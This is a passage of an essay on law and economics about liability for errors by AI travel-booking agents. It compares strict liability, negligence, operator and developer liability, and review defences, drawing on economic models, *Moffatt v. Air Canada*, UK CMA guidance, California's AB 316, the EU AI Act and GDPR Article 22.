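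Strict liability makes the customer's beliefs irrelevant only if money can fully compensate for the loss. A traveller whose agent books a room in the wrong Naples can recover the price of the room, but if she misses her sister's wedding, she may get little or nothing for that. Whether she uses the agent too much then depends on her own estimate of the risk, even when the agency is strictly liable. Strict liability also works through the price the customer pays. If the hotel's commission pays for the assistant and the traveller pays no fee, a strictly liable agency has to add a fee or itself refuse the bookings it expects to lose money on.

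### Choosing an assistant with no published error rate

A traveller choosing between two booking assistants with no published error rates can compare their fees, their speed and how pleasant they are to use, but not how often they get a booking wrong. Experience will teach her very little about that. With selective review, about 1 booking in 192 still goes wrong, so if she books four trips a year, she can expect one error every 48 years. After five years, about nine in ten such travellers will never have seen an error, and many of them will probably conclude that the assistant hardly makes any, while those who have seen one may conclude that it is very unreliable.

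This puts her in the bottom row of the table, or at best the middle. Under negligence, she and people like her will buy the wrong number of bookings, and the agency has no reason to correct them if they buy too many. Strict liability adds the expected loss to the fee, so she can compare the two assistants without knowing about their errors.

A published error rate would help less than one might expect. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) finds that when an AI's reliability varies sharply between similar tasks, benchmarks overstate the reliability users experience. If an assistant has an average error rate of 1%, a traveller who often visits towns with common names could encounter errors much more often than that.

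A notice that AI can make mistakes does even less, since it applies equally to both assistants. Businesses sometimes argue that a customer who knew of a risk accepted it, a defence called assumption of risk. Shavell concludes that courts should reject this defence where customers know the average risk but not each seller's, because accepting it would remove the seller's reason to take care.

The agency could instead offer a guarantee, which would make it strictly liable by contract. Shavell suggests that customers who realise they do not know the risk might insist on one. But a traveller who thinks errors will cost her $0.16 will not pay $1.56 extra for a guarantee against them, so the travellers who most need the guarantee are the least likely to buy it.

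### Attention as something the court leaves out

Shavell explains that the level of activity is a problem under negligence only because courts leave it out of the standard of care. They leave it out because they would otherwise have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce, and because they might struggle to find out how far someone had driven. He adds that firms will often choose wrongly about anything else the standard omits, such as research into safety technology.

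Part of human oversight is also hard for courts to assess. A court can tell from the log whether a person approved every flagged booking, but not how attentively she read them. It would also struggle to decide how many minutes she should have spent on each one.

Suppose the court requires only a logged approval of the riskiest 10% of bookings. The hypothetical agency can then tell its reviewer to glance at them instead of reading them attentively. If a glance still catches 5% of the errors in those bookings, the cost of review falls from $0.20 to $0.02 per booking, while the expected loss rises from $1.56 to $2.91. The agency saves $0.18, and travellers bear the extra $1.35 in expected losses. Under strict liability, the agency's own costs would rise from $1.76 to $2.93, so it would keep the attentive review.

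Customers' knowledge provides less protection here than the table suggests. Negligence works in the middle row, where travellers know only the average risk, because the court controls the level of care. For anything the court cannot control, a negligence rule has the same effect as no liability, so travellers are protected only if they know how attentively each agency reads its bookings, which they almost never will.

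*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which firms choose how many agents to deploy and how much to spend on verifying their work. Deploying more agents exposes a firm to more errors, which gives it more reason to verify, but only to the extent that unverified errors cost it money. As that cost approaches zero, spending on verification falls towards the minimum feasible. This result is theoretical, and a firm's reputation or an insurer's demands could make errors costly even where the law does not.

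The choice of which trips to delegate is easier for a court to judge. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan rejects legal scholar Gabriel Weil's claim that negligence law cannot cover the decision to engage in a dangerous activity. Ramakrishnan argues that an AI developer can be careless simply by releasing a risky model. He cites a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. But he accepts that few judges would let a jury blame a driver for choosing a longer and prettier route.

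Delegating bookings has something in common with both of these cases. A court might well find it careless to give a $10,000 honeymoon to an AI agent that regularly confuses cities. That line is simple to draw, and travel businesses draw similar ones for people. For example, host agencies, which independent travel advisers work through, keep novices off ticketing systems. A court is much less likely to rule that an agency should have delegated 600 of its 1,000 daily bookings instead of 700. Negligence liability can therefore keep agencies from delegating clearly unsuitable trips, but it has little effect on how many ordinary bookings they delegate that are not quite worth delegating.

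Even under strict liability, the agency's employees may hand tasks to AI when doing so loses the agency money. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* also considers an employee who chooses whether to give a task to AI. She saves the effort and her employer bears the errors, so she delegates whenever she values the saved effort more than her share of the consequences. For example, she delegates a booking if doing so costs the agency $0.56 on average but saves her work that she values at $1.00. The agency can prevent this with rules or rewards, and strict liability gives it a reason to do so.

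### Useful delegation that strict liability may prevent

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability makes a business pay for all the harm it causes even if much of the benefit goes to other people. He suggests that liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market, although they protected far more people than they harmed. Herbosch gives the example of a crash that helps a developer make later vehicles safer.

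Booking agents can have benefits of this kind. When one agency reports that its agent confuses cities with the same name, the developer can correct the fault for every other agency. If such reports were worth $0.60 per booking to the other agencies, the booking that loses $0.56 would produce a net gain of $0.04, but a strictly liable agency would still refuse it. However, most of the benefits of a booking go to people who pay for them, such as the traveller, who saves time, and the hotel, which fills a room. The objection is therefore weaker in travel than in medicine.

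Herbosch suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies could cover part of the harm where outsiders benefit. He nonetheless opposes strict liability for deployers because he considers it too inflexible, and thinks their duty of care should rise with what they know about the agent. When the system is simple and the deployer has full information about it, he thinks the ideal rule may closely resemble strict liability. A travel agency that has measured its AI agent's errors over thousands of hotel bookings seems close to that case.

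Shavell's model also assumes that claims cost nothing to settle. With selective review, 5.2 bookings in 1,000 still go wrong. If each claim took $50 of staff and legal time, strict liability would cost the invented agency $182 a day in claims on the 700 bookings worth making, more than the $168 a day of waste it would avoid on the other 300. At $10 a claim, which may be realistic for a routine refund, the cost falls to about $36 a day. Disputes about whether the agency took reasonable care would also cost money, probably more per claim. So the case for strict liability here depends a good deal on whether refunds are easy to get.

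The model also leaves out risk aversion. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability for enterprises could make insurance so expensive that the liability harms the people it should protect. He is concerned with injuries, whereas booking errors are smaller and easier to predict, unless a single fault spoils hundreds of bookings at once.

The argument also assumes that sellers compete. A seller with little competition already charges too much and sells too little, and adding expected refunds to its price may reduce sales further. *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?* (Langlais and Li, 2024) studies a monopoly that sells AI and invests in research. It finds that strict liability produces the right amount of research only if the monopoly also charges each buyer the most she would pay and a regulator sets the output.

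### The traveller's own care

A traveller who will get all her money back has little financial reason to read the confirmation screen, even though she is the most likely to notice that the agent booked the wrong Naples. Shavell therefore prefers strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim bears the loss.

Shavell proves that between strangers, no rule based on the parties' care and the size of the loss, including strict liability with the defence, can lead both to choose the right level of activity. A driver and a pedestrian would each travel the right distance only if each bore the whole loss from accidents. This problem disappears when customers buy a service, because each booking sold is also a booking bought, so one price controls both parties' activity. Strict liability with the defence is then efficient even if travellers misjudge the risk.

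Shavell makes an exception for durable goods such as lawnmowers, whose owners pay first and then decide how often to use them. An assistant sold for a flat monthly fee is similar. Each extra booking costs the subscriber nothing, and the agency compensates her for errors, so she has no reason to keep her most complicated trips away from the agent. A negligence rule would give her a reason, but only if she knew the risk. If she misjudges it, none of the rules Shavell considers is efficient. Charging per booking, with a higher fee for complicated trips, would largely avoid the problem.

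The defence also depends on courts judging the traveller's care correctly. Some American states reduce a victim's damages by her share of the fault, however large, while others award her nothing if her share exceeds half. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites Best and Donohue's finding that juries in states with such a cut-off were less likely to put the victim's share above 50%. Some juries may adjust the share to reach the result they want, although the states could also differ in other ways.

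A court cannot observe whether a traveller was paying attention, just as it cannot with an employee. It can see that she clicked "confirm", but not whether she read the destination. If judges treat the click as proof that she checked the booking, an agency can shift the cost of its AI agent's errors back to travellers by adding a confirmation screen, even if nobody reads it.

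## Operator liability, developer liability, and a defence for those who checked

The calculations so far have left out the developer. A rule that gives the agency a reason to prevent errors may remove the developer's reason to do so, and vice versa. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) includes both parties in one economic model. The developer decides how much to spend on accuracy, and the operator, the paper's term for the deployer, decides whether to check the AI's advice before following it.

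### A safe action, a risky action and a check

The operator chooses between a safe action, which earns nothing and harms nobody, and a risky action, which earns V. Circumstances are bad with probability q, in which case the risky action causes harm H to someone else and the operator loses d in reputation. A court can make another party pay for H, but the operator always bears d. In travel, the risky action might be selling a non-refundable trip with a tight connection, and the safe action might be declining to sell it.

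The operator asks the AI for advice before choosing. With probability r, the AI is reliable and its advice is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, meaning it relies on false information, and its advice is right half the time. The operator can pay k to check the advice. A check detects a hallucination with probability m and never flags a reliable answer as a hallucination.

De Chiara and colleagues compare three main rules. Under operator liability, the operator pays for the harm. Under developer liability, the developer pays if the operator was following the AI's advice. Under conditional liability, the developer pays if the operator checked the AI's advice, and otherwise the operator pays.

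Their graph of the results uses V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. Without advice, the risky action earns 4 but causes an average loss of 0.3 × (20 + 4) = 7.2 in harm and reputation. The net average loss from acting without advice, called A below, is therefore 3.2, so the operator should consider the risky action only when the AI recommends it.

Suppose the operator is liable and follows every such recommendation without checking. Its average gain per task is

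0.35(1 + r) × 4 − 0.15(1 − r) × 20 = 4.4r − 1.6

The first term is the chance that the AI rightly recommends the risky action, times the 4 it earns. The second is the chance that the AI wrongly recommends it, times the net loss of 20. If the operator instead checks each of these recommendations and goes ahead only when the check finds nothing, its average gain is

3.08r − 0.42

The check removes 80% of the wrong recommendations, but it also removes some that were right by luck, and it costs 0.2 each time. At r = 0.5, for example, the risky action has a 12.5% chance of causing harm when it is recommended, and a check that finds nothing lowers this to 3.75%. The average gain rises from 0.60 to 1.12.

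Checking is better than refusing the risky action when 3.08r − 0.42 is above zero, and better than following the AI blindly when it is above 4.4r − 1.6. In general symbols, the lowest and highest reliability at which a liable operator checks are

[(1 − m)A + k] / [(1 − m)A + k + 2(1 − q)(V − k)]

[mA − k] / [mA − k + 2(1 − q)k]

With these values, the thresholds are 0.84/6.16, or about 0.14, and 2.36/2.64, or about 0.89. Below 0.14, the AI is too unreliable to be worth using even with a check. Above 0.89, its mistakes are too rare to justify the cost of checking. Both decisions are also best for everyone together at any given reliability, because a liable operator bears all the costs of its choice.

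If the developer is liable, the operator's own gain is 1.4 + 1.4r without a check and 0.18 + 2.48r with one. The first is larger at every possible reliability r, so the operator never checks. A check is of no use to the operator because it would want to go ahead even if the check exposed a hallucination. Its expected reputational loss from doing so is only 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which is less than the 4 it earns.

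An operator with more reputation to lose (d = 16 instead of 4) would check at reliabilities between about 0.06 and 0.61 even if the developer paid for the harm. If the operator were fully liable, it would check between about 0.23 and 0.95. Developer liability would then lead to too few checks of good AI and some checks of AI so poor that nobody should use it. De Chiara and colleagues show that developer liability can even make an operator too cautious. When checking is less effective, an operator that is not liable may know that it will not check, and so refuse an AI to protect its reputation, even though a liable operator would use that AI with care.

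### Accuracy that the operator cannot see

Operator liability leads the operator to check the right amount, but in this model it gives the developer no reason to improve the AI. The operator knows the general state of the technology but cannot see what the developer has spent on accuracy, so it will not pay more for a better product. Spending on accuracy would therefore only reduce the developer's profit. The operator expects the developer not to spend, and assumes that the AI is no better than the baseline.

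A liable developer does gain from accuracy, because it avoids a damages payment for each mistake it prevents. If nobody checks, raising reliability saves the developer qH/2 = 3 per unit of r (0.03 per percentage point). If the operator checks, the saving falls to (1 − m)qH/2 = 0.6 per unit, because the check would have caught most of the mistakes. A good human reviewer can therefore weaken a liable developer's incentive to improve its product.

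De Chiara and colleagues draw their graph assuming that raising reliability by Δ from a baseline r₀ costs 5[(1 + r₀)Δ]². The table shows the total gain per task under the same assumption, after subtracting all harm and the cost of the improvement.

| Baseline reliability | Total gain, operator liable | Reliability after investment, developer liable | Total gain, developer liable |
|---|---|---|---|
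| 0.2 | 0.20, with checking | AI not sold | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.12, with checking | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 2.04, with checking | 0.89 | 2.19 |
| 0.9 | 2.36, without checking | 0.98 | 2.60 |

The two rules are equally good at a baseline of about 0.65. Below that, operator liability is better, provided the AI is good enough to use at all, because checking matters more than extra accuracy. Above it, developer liability is better. Between 0.65 and 0.89, a liable operator would be right to check the AI it has, but everyone together would do better with a liable developer, a more accurate AI and no checks. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that operator liability can be better only where it leads to checking, and that developer liability is always better once the technology is good enough.

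They also consider actions worth taking without any advice, which they call low-risk. For these actions, the operator makes the same decisions whoever is liable, so developer liability is always better because it gives the developer more reason to invest. Ordinary hotel bookings probably belong in this group, since agencies made them long before they had AI.

The values in the table depend heavily on there being only one operator, so the savings from that operator alone have to justify the whole cost of any improvement. If two identical operators used the same AI, a liable developer would save twice as much from the same spending. With the paper's figures, developer liability would then be better at every baseline, including those where operator liability is better in the table. Real developers sell to far more than two businesses, but they cannot fix errors that come from one agency's own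 settings or supplier data. For those errors, the one-operator version is more realistic.

The assumption that the operator can't see the AI's accuracy also favours developer liability. An operator that can see it will pay less for an inaccurate AI. De Chiara and colleagues find that, in that case, operator liability produces both the right checks and the right investment. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, reach the same conclusion for users who judge accuracy correctly.

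A large travel agency may come close to this. With 1,000 bookings a day and an error rate of 1%, it has about ten errors a day to learn from, and after a few weeks it can compare one developer's agent with another's. An agency with ten bookings a day and an error rate of 0.2% will see one error every fifty days on average, too few to learn much from. So operator liability should put more pressure on developers through large customers than through small ones.

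Customers may also overestimate the AI's accuracy, which Obidzinski and Oytana model as automation bias. The benefit of a user's effort is proportional to the chance that the AI is wrong, so a user who believes that a 90% accurate system is 95% accurate expects only half the actual benefit from thinking for herself. Even a fully liable user then makes too little effort, and the developer can profit from her mistake by choosing the wrong level of accuracy.

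Moving part of the liability to the developer can help in that case, but Obidzinski and Oytana cannot say in general whether it will. The user then has less at stake, which in itself reduces her effort further. Her effort rises only if the developer responds by making the AI less accurate and this makes her more careful. For a travel agency, measuring the agent's real error rate seems a more direct solution.

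### When the developer decides how often a person steps in

Developers also choose how much their AI does before it hands a task to a person. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) study that choice in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*. In their model, autonomy is the share of situations that the AI handles alone, and harm occurs only when a person has to take over. People pay less attention as autonomy rises, so they do worse when they have to take over. The model applies better to an employee who takes over when the agent cannot rebook a disrupted trip than to one who approves the agent's bookings.

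In their numerical example, each intervention costs the user 40 in effort.

| Autonomy | Chance a person must step in | Expected harm each time | Development cost | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 |

High autonomy is best overall, although each handover goes worse. But a quarter of users do not foresee their own inattention and will pay only for the effort they save, which is 16 with low autonomy and 32 with high. If users bear the harm and the developer sells to everyone at those prices, it makes 11 from low autonomy and 7 from high, so it chooses low. (The price of 16 is slightly too high, since users who foresee the harm would value the low-autonomy version at only 14. At that price the developer makes 9, and the choice is the same.)

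If the developer bears the harm, it loses 1 on low autonomy and makes 1 on high, so it prefers the better design. However, it can make 2 by raising the price to 42 and selling only to the three-quarters of users who understand the risk. The rest go without, and the total expected cost rises to 48. In this example, making the developer liable improves the AI but leaves people worse off than making users liable, which would result in a total expected cost of 41.

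Obidzinski and Oytana then let users become more attentive by making more effort, and assume that all users foresee their lapses. In that version, the best rule makes users liable for everything. This differs from the result of De Chiara and colleagues largely because users can observe autonomy before they buy, so the developer can charge for it. An agency quickly learns how many trips its agent hands over to staff, but may take months to learn how often the agent is wrong. The agency's liability is therefore more likely to influence the handover rate than the error rate.

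### Splitting the loss between operator and developer

A court or legislator might divide the harm between operator and developer to encourage both checking and investment. De Chiara and colleagues expect a split to bring part of the benefit of each rule. With their parameter values, however, an equal split produces no checking and halves the developer's reason to improve the AI. At a reliability of 0.5, the operator checks only if it bears at least 57% of the harm, and at 0.8, at least 74%.

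The operator's decision also depends on how much of the harm is compensated. With the same figures, an operator that is liable for all the harm but expects to pay for only half of it, perhaps because many travellers never claim, stops checking, just as an operator with a half share does. In this case, though, the developer does not pay the other half.

### A defence for an operator that checked

Another way to involve both businesses is a review defence, under which a deployer escapes liability or bears less of it if it shows that a person checked the agent's output. *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes an early, related rule called "manufacturer residual liability". Under this rule, operators and victims pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer pays for all others, whether or not the product had a defect.

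This works well in their model. Operators take reasonable care, as they do under ordinary negligence, and the manufacturer invests in safer machines because it pays for the remaining accidents. The price of a machine includes the expected damages, which discourages operators from using it too often. But the court in this model can compare the care an operator took with the right amount. Guerra and colleagues give examples of negligence such as skipping maintenance or ignoring the machine's alerts, which usually leave some evidence.

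Under conditional liability, the third rule of De Chiara and colleagues, the court needs less information. It needs to know only whether the operator checked and, in one version, what the check found. With the values above, if the court knows both, the operator checks at any reliability below about 0.93, instead of only between 0.14 and 0.89. This is somewhat too much checking, but in the middle range the operator checks when it should and acts on what it finds, while the developer still has some reason to invest.

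If the operator can prove only that it checked, the result is much worse. It then checks at any reliability below about 0.95 and goes ahead whatever the check finds. At a reliability of 0.5, the total gain per task is 0.48, compared with 0.60 with no check and 1.12 with a check that the operator acts on. The operator spends an average of 0.12 per task on checks that move the loss to the developer but prevent no harm.

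The developer can respond by improving the AI or by refusing to sell it. But once the AI is reliable enough that the operator stops checking, the developer is no longer liable and has no further reason to invest in improving it. Simple developer liability does better at that stage.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that where operators can prove they checked, operator liability can beat both alternatives only if four conditions hold. Checking must be worth its cost, the AI must be of middling reliability, and the operator must have little reputation at stake and be unable to prove what the check found. They add that some of these conditions may not be hard to meet. The last condition seems likely to hold in a travel agency, whose log may show that an employee approved a booking but not that she had doubts about it. The agency also designs the form, so it can leave out a space for recording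 doubts.

### Checking only to shift liability

The clearest case of waste involves low-risk actions. Let h be the chance of harm after the AI has recommended the action. An operator that does not check expects to pay hH in damages. If it checks, it goes ahead in any case, because the action is worth taking even without advice. It then pays only if the check exposed the hallucination, which makes its expected damages hmH. The check saves it h(1 − m)H and costs k, so it checks whenever

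H > k / [(1 − m)h]

The check never changes what the operator does, so all of k is wasted. This is purely defensive review, meaning human review done to reduce the deployer's liability, whether or not it reduces errors enough to justify its cost.

Because of the term 1 − m, a worse check is more attractive to the operator. If q is 0.1 and r is 0.5, with the other values unchanged, the chance of harm after a recommendation is 1 in 28. The operator then pays for a check only if it exposes fewer than 72% of hallucinations, because a better reviewer would too often produce evidence against the operator, her own employer.

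The formula covers only actions that the operator would take regardless of what the check found. A travel agency that discovers a wrong booking can usually correct it, so its checks can have value. Suppose the invented agency from the earlier table again has an error rate of 1%, and a new rule excuses it from liability for any booking that a person approved.

| Review | Agency's own cost per booking | Cost left to others | Total cost |
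|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $0.00 | $3.00 |
| Glance at every booking | $0.20 | $2.85 | $3.05 |
| Attentive review of every booking | $2.00 | $0.60 | $2.60 |
| Attentive review of the riskiest 10% | $1.40 | $0.36 | $1.76 |

The agency chooses the glance, which is the worst of the four options for society. It chose selective review when it was liable for every error, so the defence raises the total cost by $1.29 per booking, or $1,290 a day at 1,000 bookings. Selective review is now unattractive because the agency still owes $1.20 per booking for errors among the 90% that nobody approved. The rule penalises the agency for leaving the safer bookings unread, even though that was the sensible decision.

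The waste continues until the agent becomes much more accurate. Compared with no review, a glance is worth its cost to society only if the agent gets more than 1 booking in 75 wrong, but the agency gains from glancing until the error rate falls below 1 in 1,500. Between those rates, its employees glance at and approve every booking purely for legal protection.

The law can make the developer pay for the excused losses or leave travellers to bear them. If the developer pays, travellers receive compensation and the developer has a reason to improve the agent. But the agency's costs are the same either way, so it still chooses the glance.

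A partial defence would do less damage. If approval halved the agency's liability for a booking, the glance would cost the agency about $1.63 and selective review $1.58, so it would keep selective review. It would switch to the glance only if approval removed more than about 52% of its liability. That threshold depends on the invented numbers, but a modest reduction in liability for review is clearly safer than a complete defence.

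The defence could also depend on the quality of the review. Suppose the court excused only approvals by reviewers who had been shown to catch 80% of errors, for instance in a test with planted errors. A glance would then give the agency no protection and cost it $3.05, so it would again choose selective review, at $1.40. Such a defence is close to an ordinary negligence rule with a well-chosen standard. Obidzinski and Oytana (2022) find that a negligence rule generally gives the best result "when it can be used".

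### Approval can be proved, but attention usually cannot

A court can apply such a rule only to behaviour it can verify. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) assume in their model that nobody can observe how hard the user thinks, and they conclude that a negligence rule cannot apply to that effort. In *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts*, Shavell (2018) gives the example of drivers who, under negligence, may often text at the wheel because they expect that nobody will be able to prove it.

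The model of De Chiara and colleagues leaves out part of this difficulty, because it includes only one kind of check, with a fixed cost and a fixed detection rate. An operator that wants the defence must carry out the whole check, even if it then ignores the result. A real agency can also decide how much time to spend on each approval. A glance and an attentive reading leave the same entry in the log, so a defence based on the log encourages the agency to choose the glance, which costs less. The likely result is nominal review, meaning a recorded approval by someone without the time, information or power to catch errors.

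Better records would narrow the gap. The agency could log how long each booking stayed on the screen, though an employee can leave a page open for four minutes without reading it. The number of bookings that reviewers reject may be more informative. At an error rate of 1%, reviewers who read all 1,000 daily bookings carefully should reject about eight a day, while reviewers who only glance at them should reject about one every two days. A court that saw hundreds of thousands of approvals and almost no rejections would have good reason to doubt the review, unless the agency could show that its agent was unusually accurate.

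An agency that knows courts will apply that test can game it by telling its staff to reject a few harmless bookings each day. To detect this, a court would have to check whether the rejected bookings were really wrong and how many wrong ones got through. The court would then be measuring errors, and it might be simpler to make the agency pay for them.

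## What courts and regulators ask of a deployer's oversight

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, made the airline pay for its chatbot's mistake. The tribunal found that the airline had taken too little care, but gave almost no indication of how much care would have been enough.

On the day in November 2022 that Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out such claims. Moffatt paid the full fare of C$1,630.36 to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction within a week of booking the first flight. After months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot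 had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this meant in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. (The BBC later misattributed his summary to the airline.) He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

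Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, an exception to the courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial loss. Moffatt had to show that the airline had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. Rivers dealt with carelessness in one sentence, finding that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". He reasoned that the airline had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the website against another. He did not discuss testing, error rates or whether any employee reviewed the chatbot's answers. Air Canada had not told him what kind of chatbot it was, and the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that it may not have used AI. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

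The legal test in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* was still negligence, so an airline that brought test results and records of human review might have had a defence. But when a tribunal infers carelessness from a wrong answer and the company's silence, the result is close to strict liability. The decision is weak guidance for other courts. In a 2024 message, the law scholar Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision in which the problem was "only rather superficially analyzed".

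*Moffatt* is more informative about leaving the checking to customers. A link to the correct policy did not protect the airline. A confirmation screen showing "Naples, Florida" would probably protect an agency better, because the traveller would see the mistake before paying, without having to look on another page. The tribunal also left open whether contract terms could have helped, since Air Canada relied on its terms but never produced a copy.

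### Responsibility without a human at fault

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026. The CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplies the agent.

The CMA asks for "a human in the loop, actively checking" that the agent makes correct decisions. Its examples are closer to checking a sample of decisions afterwards, which costs less than having an employee approve each one in advance. If an agent processes refunds, someone with appropriate experience should regularly review its exchanges with customers. The reviewer should check that decisions reflect what each customer asked for and any differences in time limits or amounts due. If the agent keeps making a mistake, the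 business should quickly change the prompts or workflows.

The CMA sets no sample size or catch rate, but it describes what the reviewer should find out, which a log of approvals would not show. In another example, an agent searches for deals on a customer's behalf, and its results should match the customer's criteria. Comparing the results with the criteria would also catch the Florida room.

Even good review does not excuse an unlawful outcome. The CMA says the business is ultimately responsible if its agent does something illegal, so review helps only by preventing violations or by letting the business correct them before they spread. The possible penalty is also much larger than most booking losses. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, which is £5 million for a travel agency with a turnover of £50 million. A fault that spoiled fifty bookings at £300 each would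 cost travellers £15,000. A fine near the maximum seems improbable in such a case, but the possibility could lead a cautious agency to spend more on review than it is worth.

California's legislators addressed the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, enacted by AB 316, has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI from defending a claim on the ground that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law's immediate effect is probably small. In its analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited *Moffatt* as an attempt at this defence but knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it.

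The committee also stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that the bill would exclude all evidence about the AI, but the final text expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. An agency in California can still argue that it reviewed bookings with reasonable care, that the developer trained the agent badly, or that the traveller should have typed "Italy". The new section does not change how human review counts under ordinary negligence law, and it does not define adequate review.

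AB 316 removes one possible reason to avoid human review. If a deployer could escape liability by showing that the AI acted alone, involving an employee would weaken that defence.

### Oversight duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains more detailed rules on oversight, but they apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limitations, to interpret, override or reverse its output, to stop it, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

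These rules would prevent some kinds of nominal review. For example, an employee lacks authority if they may not cancel a booking, and lacks training if they have never learned that the agent confuses cities. But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or mentions the time an employee needs for each decision, although a court might count time as part of the necessary support. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between developers and deployers. The developer must make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, while the deployer, which is largely free to organise its own staff, decides how many outputs each person reviews.

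The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026) gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason.

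An ordinary booking agent will still fall outside these rules. Annex III of the AI Act covers uses in eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring and border control, but not travel bookings or retail refunds. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive. A booking agent is not a safety component of a regulated product either.

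An agent that also decides whether a traveller may pay for a holiday in instalments might be high-risk, because it could be assessing her creditworthiness. AI software that measures how well an agency's employees review bookings might be high-risk too, because Annex III includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. An agency could avoid this by having a manager, rather than software, run the test with planted errors.

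Adding a human reviewer would not by itself take any of these systems out of the high-risk category. The Commission explains that a system's classification depends on its purpose, which human involvement does not change. At most, the kind of human involvement can help to show that the AI performs a narrow or preparatory task, or only improves work that a person has already completed. A developer also cannot avoid the rules by dividing a high-risk task among several linked agents, because the Commission would assess them together.

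### When human involvement changes which rules apply

Data protection law comes closer to offering a review defence. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the automated decision is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents, but the business must then provide safeguards. If an employee takes a meaningful part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply.

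Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives a business a reason to appoint a reviewer who does very little. The Dutch data protection authority, in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), quotes European guidelines that forbid "fabricating human involvement" to avoid the article. Under the guidelines' test, which the Spanish authority (AEPD) sets out in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

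Suppose an agent recommends refusing a traveller a refund. An employee who sees the recommendation but not the traveller's messages does not meaningfully review it. The case is harder if the employee has the messages but only 24 seconds to read them. The Dutch authority acknowledged that the meaning of "meaningful" was not yet fully settled. In a draft impact assessment, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the requirement inconsistently.

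Review by an employee who almost always follows the agent may not be enough either. In its *SCHUFA* decision, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a broad interpretation of Article 22. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation to refuse a refund might count as the decision even if an employee sends the refusal.

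For travel, the article's main limitation is its scope, which fits an agent that refuses a refund better than one that books the wrong hotel while trying to follow a traveller's instructions. Many refused refunds may also be too small to count as significant, though refusing money a traveller is legally owed arguably has a legal effect.

The UK replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a framework based on safeguards. Stricter limits remain for some sensitive data, according to the law firm Wiggin. A request for a wheelchair-accessible room might reveal such data. Otherwise, a business can usually let an AI agent make significant decisions if people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene. The business therefore gains less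 from using a token reviewer to escape the rules. The new rules also direct employees' time towards disputed decisions, as a travel agency does when it staffs a route for corrections.

### Proposed standards for judging care

A court could treat the agent like an employee. If the same mistake would have been careless for a human clerk, the deployer would have to pay, however well it had supervised the agent. The deployer would then benefit only from review that prevents errors or reduces their cost.

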